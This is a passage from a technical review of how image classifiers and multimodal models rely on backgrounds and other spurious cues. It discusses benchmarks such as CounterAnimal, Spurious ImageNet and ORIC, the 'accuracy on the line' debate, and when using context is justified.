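4. They ran one version of CLIP on the photographs and kept the animals for which its accuracy differed by more than 5 points between backgrounds. The background with the highest accuracy became the "easy" group and the one with the lowest became the "hard" group.

This left 45 kinds of animal, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs. The CLIP version used for the selection recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% on grass. It recognised 87.8% of vultures against the sky and 41.8% in trees.

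Over the whole dataset, that model's accuracy fell from 67.1% to 37.0%. This 30-point drop is an overestimate because the researchers chose the backgrounds on which this model did worst. The other 20 CLIP versions they tested lost between 9 and 24 points. Larger networks lost less. Among those trained on LAION-2B's two billion captioned images, the drop ranged from 24.2 points for the smallest to 10.6 for the largest. Adding training images alone didn't reliably reduce the drop, but filtering them more carefully did.

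Wang, Lin and colleagues also report that ordinary ImageNet classifiers lose less accuracy than CLIP does. The fairest comparison is between models with similar accuracy on the easy group.

| Model | Training images | Easy | Hard | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 points |
| ResNet-101 | ImageNet | 81.8% | 68.2% | 13.6 points |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's collection | 85.4% | 70.3% | 15.1 points |
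| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 points |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DataComp (filtered) | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 points |
| ConvNext-L | ImageNet | 89.1% | 81.5% | 7.7 points |

ImageNet classifiers have an advantage of 2–5 points in these pairs, more than sampling error would explain. But the comparison favours them, because the backgrounds were chosen for lowering CLIP's accuracy. They were also trained on labelled photographs of the same kinds of animals.

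Wang, Lin and colleagues tested whether captions help, since a caption can mention the background separately from the animal. They used objects on coloured backgrounds, with 80% of the images in each class sharing a colour assigned to that class. Fine-tuning CLIP with its usual objective gave no noticeable advantage over ordinary supervised training, even when the captions named the colour.

### What else changes with the background

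A vulture in the sky is flying, while one in a tree is usually perched. As in NICO, the two groups can therefore differ in pose, distance and lighting as well as scenery.

*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) later repeated the test with a method that separates the object from its surroundings before classifying it. For two strong CLIP models, the gaps between the groups stayed at about 10 and 6 points, nearly the same as without the method. This suggests that something other than the background caused most of each gap. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) hid different regions of each image and measured how CLIP's answer changed. It attributes the errors mainly to viewpoint, the animal's size in the image, and confusion between similar species.

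These results suggest that a drop on CounterAnimal is an upper estimate of the background's effect, and for the best models it may be far above the true effect. They don't rule out background shortcuts in CLIP, because cutting out an animal is imperfect and the first paper makes its argument only for some models.

### Labels triggered by the surroundings alone

Every image in Waterbirds, UrbanCars and Spawrious contains an object from one of the classes, so these datasets can't test whether a classifier would report a hummingbird when the image shows only a bird feeder.

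Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, searched ImageNet for cues of this kind. They call a spurious feature harmful if it is enough to trigger a class without the object. A classifier's score for class $k$ is a sum over its internal features, and they regrouped this sum into components along which the training images of that class vary most:

$$f_k(x) = \sum_{l} \alpha_l(x) + c_k$$

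Here $\alpha_l(x)$ is the contribution of component $l$ and $c_k$ is a constant. One component for "hummingbird" responded to red feeders, which are visible in about 15% of that class's training images. For each of the 1,000 classes, a person inspected ten components by looking at the training images that activated each one most and an artificial image generated to activate it. This took about 13 hours in all. After a second person checked the results, 322 harmful features in 233 classes remained.

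The researchers then looked for real photographs that contained the cue but not the object. Classifiers labelled feeders as hummingbirds, graffiti as freight cars and eucalyptus leaves as koalas. Some of the feeders had bees on them, and "bee" is also an ImageNet class, but the classifiers still predicted "hummingbird".

Neuhaus and colleagues built Spurious ImageNet by collecting 75 photographs for each of 100 of these cues. It measures the probability that a classifier gives a real picture of the class a higher score for that class than a picture with only the cue. A perfect classifier would reach 1, and a score of 0.5 means the classifier can't tell the two kinds of picture apart.

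| Model | Pretraining | Score |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 used for the search | None beyond ImageNet | 0.630 |
| ConvNeXt-L | None beyond ImageNet | 0.803 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k | 0.910 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, fine-tuned on ImageNet | LAION-2B | 0.912 |
| BEiT-L/16 | ImageNet-21k | 0.921 |

ImageNet-21k is a larger version of ImageNet in which some of the cues, such as bird feeders, are separate classes. Pretraining on it helps, but even at a score of 0.921, a picture without the object ranks above one with it about 8% of the time. The dataset includes only pictures in which at least two of four ImageNet classifiers classified the cue as the object. These are difficult cases, so the 8% isn't an error rate for everyday photographs.

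This selection may also explain why studies disagree about CLIP. *From What to How* (2025) tested CLIP on spurious cues, including 50 from Neuhaus and colleagues, and found it more robust than linear classifiers. CounterAnimal gave the opposite ranking. Many of the cues in the first test came from ImageNet, and the backgrounds in the second came from CLIP's own failures, so each kind of model looks better when tested on the other's weaknesses. Neither result shows which kind relies more on shortcuts in general.

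How much spurious cues affect accuracy depends at least as much on the class as on the model. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) sorted natural images of each class by how strongly they show its spurious cues, and compared the accuracy of 89 models on the images with the strongest and weakest cues. The gaps differed greatly between classes, but models tended to have similar gaps for the same classes, with an average correlation of 0.69 between pairs of models. A model's score for gulls and sparrows on pasted backgrounds is therefore weak evidence about how it will classify buses or koalas.

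### Asking a multimodal model what is there

Multimodal language models take an image and a question and answer in words. Wang, Lin and colleagues tested two early ones on CounterAnimal, with 20 animal names to choose from. MiniGPT-4's accuracy fell from 48.0% on the easy group to 39.7% on the hard group, and LLaVA-1.5's fell from 40.1% to 30.1%. Both drops are smaller than those of most CLIP models, but accuracy on the easy group is also much lower. The table comparing them with CLIP gives the same CLIP scores for 20 names as the paper reports for 1,000, so at least one set of scores is probably wrong.

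*MM-SpuBench* (2024) uses multiple-choice questions written by OpenAI's GPT-4V. The researchers started with photographs for which CLIP ranked the correct class too low, but not so low that the label was likely to be wrong. GPT-4V then described the object by its position and misleading surroundings. For a picture of a boot held over a bathroom sink, the question is what stands "next to the hygiene products". The right answer is "a footwear object", and one wrong answer is "a container for liquids".

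| Model | Background questions | Nearby-object questions | Relative-size questions | All 2,400 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 83.6% | 85.3% | 67.6% | 80.9% |
| GPT-4o | 80.6% | 83.9% | 60.9% | 78.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.4% | 83.7% | 64.8% | 77.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5, 7 billion parameters | 34.2% | 32.7% | 37.4% | 33.7% |

Guessing would give 25%. The results are from 2024 and don't measure how far accuracy falls when object and scene conflict, because there are no matching questions about boots in shoe shops. Wrong answers may also come from the wording, which points towards toiletries. Still, the three stronger models had more trouble with unusual sizes than with backgrounds, which fits the criticism of CounterAnimal.

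Li, Ling and colleagues (2025), in *ORIC*, came closer to a comparison. They took 50 yes-or-no questions from an older benchmark, POPE, and changed the object in each one, keeping the picture and the correct answer the same. For a picture of a baseball field, they replaced a question about a baseball bat with one about a vehicle in the background, and for a field with a cow, they replaced a question about an absent truck with one about an absent sheep. The accuracy of four models, including GPT-5, fell from 96–100% to 56–60%.

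Li, Ling and colleagues attribute this fall purely to the conflict between object and scene, but the swap also changes other things. For example, a vehicle behind the players may be harder to see than a bat, and a cow looks more like a sheep than like a truck.

The full benchmark has 2,000 questions about everyday photographs from MSCOCO. For the "yes" questions, GPT-5 was given a list of the larger objects in each photograph, but not the photograph itself, and identified smaller objects in it as unlikely to appear there. For the "no" questions, CLIP selected the absent objects that best matched the scene. Both kinds of error were common in every model listed here.

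| Model | Misses an unexpected object | Reports an absent object that fits the scene |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 29.1% | 11.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 25.5% | 15.3% |
| InternVL3-9B | 28.5% | 17.7% |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 18.4% | 31.2% |
| Grounding DINO 1.5 Pro, an object detector | 8.3% | 44.9% |

Models report objects that the scene suggests but that aren't there. Part of the difference between models comes from how readily they answer "yes", since the models that miss the fewest real objects also report the most absent ones.

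Li, Ling and colleagues compared objects of similar size in POPE and in their own benchmark, *ORIC*, which is a better control for the missed objects than the 50 swapped questions. GPT-5 found 94.3% of the large objects in POPE and 84.3% of those in *ORIC*; for medium-sized objects, it found 88.5% and 71.7%. In every size class, GPT-5, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3 found a share of the objects that was 10–19 points lower in *ORIC* than in POPE. The objects still differ in other ways, but this gap is a more believable estimate than the drop of about 40 points.

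Training can reduce the errors somewhat. After reinforcement learning on 600 similar questions about other photographs, Qwen3-VL reported absent objects 10.2% of the time, down from 15.3%, and missed 24.1% of the unexpected objects, down from 25.5%. The training therefore mostly made the model infer fewer objects from the scene, and hardly improved its ability to detect unexpected ones.

### Accuracy on the line

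Models that are more accurate on familiar data are often more accurate on shifted data too. This pattern is called "accuracy on the line" because the models fall close to a line when the two accuracies are plotted against each other. Where it holds, improving accuracy on familiar data should be enough to improve accuracy on shifted data.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) conclude instead, in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, that a benchmark is probably unsuitable for testing harmful shortcuts if accuracy on familiar and shifted data rises together. In a suitable benchmark, models that exploited such shortcuts would gain accuracy on familiar data and lose it on shifted data. According to an earlier paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, this requires the misleading correlation to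 reverse or become much weaker outside the training distribution.

The earlier formula for a classifier that sometimes follows the background, $(1-r)\,a + r\,h$, gives a simplified version of this condition. Relying more on the background raises accuracy if the background points to the right class more often ($h$) than the classifier judges objects correctly ($a$), and lowers it if the reverse is true. It therefore helps in training and hurts in the test only if

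$$h_{\text{test}} < a < h_{\text{train}}$$

Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an article about the study, reports that the audit covered image datasets from two collections, DomainBed and WILDS, and a set of online comments. Most of the datasets failed the audit. The article doesn't mention Waterbirds, UrbanCars, NICO, MetaCoCo or Spawrious, but the way these benchmarks were built allows a rough check.

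| Dataset | Background points to the right class in training | In the test |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 95% | 50% overall, 0% in the minority groups |
| UrbanCars | 95% for each cue | 50% overall, 0% where that cue is unusual |
| Spawrious, O2O-Hard | About 94% | 0% |
| Spawrious, M2M | 100% for the right pair of breeds | 0% |
| NICO++, foxes and wolves | 64% | No learned pairing, because the contexts are new |
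| MetaCoCo | Depends on the episode | Depends on the episode |

Waterbirds, UrbanCars and Spawrious can meet the condition. The usual NICO++ tests mostly can't, because a network that recognises foxes correctly more than 64% of the time gains nothing in training by following the context instead. The low concept shift of NICO++, which Zhang and colleagues present as a strength, is useful for testing whether a network still recognises objects in a new scene, but it is closer to a warning sign in a test of shortcuts. NICO's adversarial setting could meet the condition, as could MetaCoCo episodes in which each context points to a wrong class.

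The condition also depends on the network. In this simple model, a network that classified birds with 97% accuracy would gain nothing from a background that matches the label 95% of the time, so the same dataset can be a good test for a weak network but a poor test for a strong one. Real networks combine both kinds of evidence, so the boundary won't be this sharp.

A straight line doesn't prove that shortcuts are harmless. In an invented example, model A recognises objects with 80% accuracy and follows the context in 10% of images, while model B recognises them with 95% accuracy and follows the context in 30%. The context points to the correct class in 95% of the training images and 80% of the test images.

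| Images | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Same mix as training | 81.5% | 95.0% |
| Whole test set | 80.0% | 90.5% |
| The fifth of the test set with misleading contexts | 72.0% | 66.5% |

Model B scores higher on the whole test because it is better at recognising objects, and this hides its larger losses on the misleading fifth. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for such subsets in existing benchmarks with a method called OODSelect. They found groups of related images for which accuracy on the line does not hold. Such a search can always find some subset by chance, so it matters that the images in each group have something in common. The result also suggests that some failed benchmarks may still be useful if researchers report parts of them separately.

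A broken correlation between in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is a reason to look for a shortcut, but it doesn't prove that there is one. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) attributes inverse correlations to spurious features and expects them mainly when the shift is large. But *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) shows that noisy data can also break the correlation, if a classifier gives weight to irrelevant features and the shift happens to change those features in a direction that lowers accuracy. Finding out whether the background is responsible requires checking the images.

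### Is using the context a mistake?

The background can help identify an object. A small grey blur beside a keyboard, for example, is probably a mouse. It is therefore hard to defend treating all reliance on the background as an error, as much of this research does. People use such cues too. Neuhaus and colleagues accept that context makes human judgements more confident, and Li, Ling and colleagues cite experiments in which unexpected scenes disrupted people's recognition of objects.

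Ignoring the context can also lower accuracy where the usual correlation holds. This happened with group DRO on Waterbirds and with the network that Xiao and colleagues trained on random backgrounds, although the edges left by pasting objects onto new backgrounds may explain part of that network's drop.

Probability theory supports a middle position. The odds that an object is present equal the odds suggested by the scene, multiplied by how strongly the object's own appearance favours it:

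$$\frac{P(\text{present} \mid \text{image})}{P(\text{absent} \mid \text{image})} = \frac{P(\text{present} \mid \text{scene})}{P(\text{absent} \mid \text{scene})} \times \frac{P(\text{appearance} \mid \text{present, scene})}{P(\text{appearance} \mid \text{absent, scene})}$$

Suppose one office picture in 10,000 contains a train. If a picture shows a blurred shape that is 20 times more likely to appear when a train is present than when one isn't, the odds are still about 500 to 1 against a train, and "no" is the sensible answer. If the train is in plain view and that ratio is a million, the odds are about 100 to 1 in favour. In one of Li, Ling and colleagues' examples, GPT-5 missed a prominent train in an office, which is a clear error because the visible object should have outweighed the scene.

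The bees labelled as hummingbirds are the same kind of error, and the empty feeders are another, since there the scene supplied the whole answer. Removing such cues can be cheap. Neuhaus and colleagues subtracted the positive contributions of the harmful components $S_k$ from the class score, without retraining the network:

$$f_k^{\text{fixed}}(x) = f_k(x) - \sum_{l \in S_k} \max\{\alpha_l(x),\, 0\}$$

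This raised their ResNet-50's score on Spurious ImageNet from 0.630 to 0.763 and lowered its ImageNet accuracy by only 0.6 points. Some of the correct answers it lost had been right for a poor reason, for example "puck" for a cropped picture with no visible puck. For the larger models they report, ImageNet accuracy changed by at most 0.1 points, but the Spurious ImageNet score usually improved much less.

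How much context a classifier should use therefore depends on how often the usual correlation fails in the images it will receive. In Sagawa and colleagues' search on Waterbirds, group DRO was 3.5 points less accurate than ERM on the training mix but at least 27.7 points more accurate on ERM's worst group. Suppose that a share $q$ of new images comes from ERM's worst group and the rest follow the training mix. Group DRO is then certain to do better once

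$$27.7\,q > 3.5\,(1-q)$$

or when $q$ is more than about 11%. Below that, ERM's use of the background may be worth its cost, if errors on rare birds are no worse than other errors.

Average accuracy can be the wrong standard even when a correlation holds. Stanford HAI describes a classifier for collapsed lungs that had learned to look for chest tubes, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. On X-rays from the same hospitals, the tube would still predict the label well, but it wouldn't help with patients who have a collapsed lung and no tube yet, and they are the ones who need the diagnosis.
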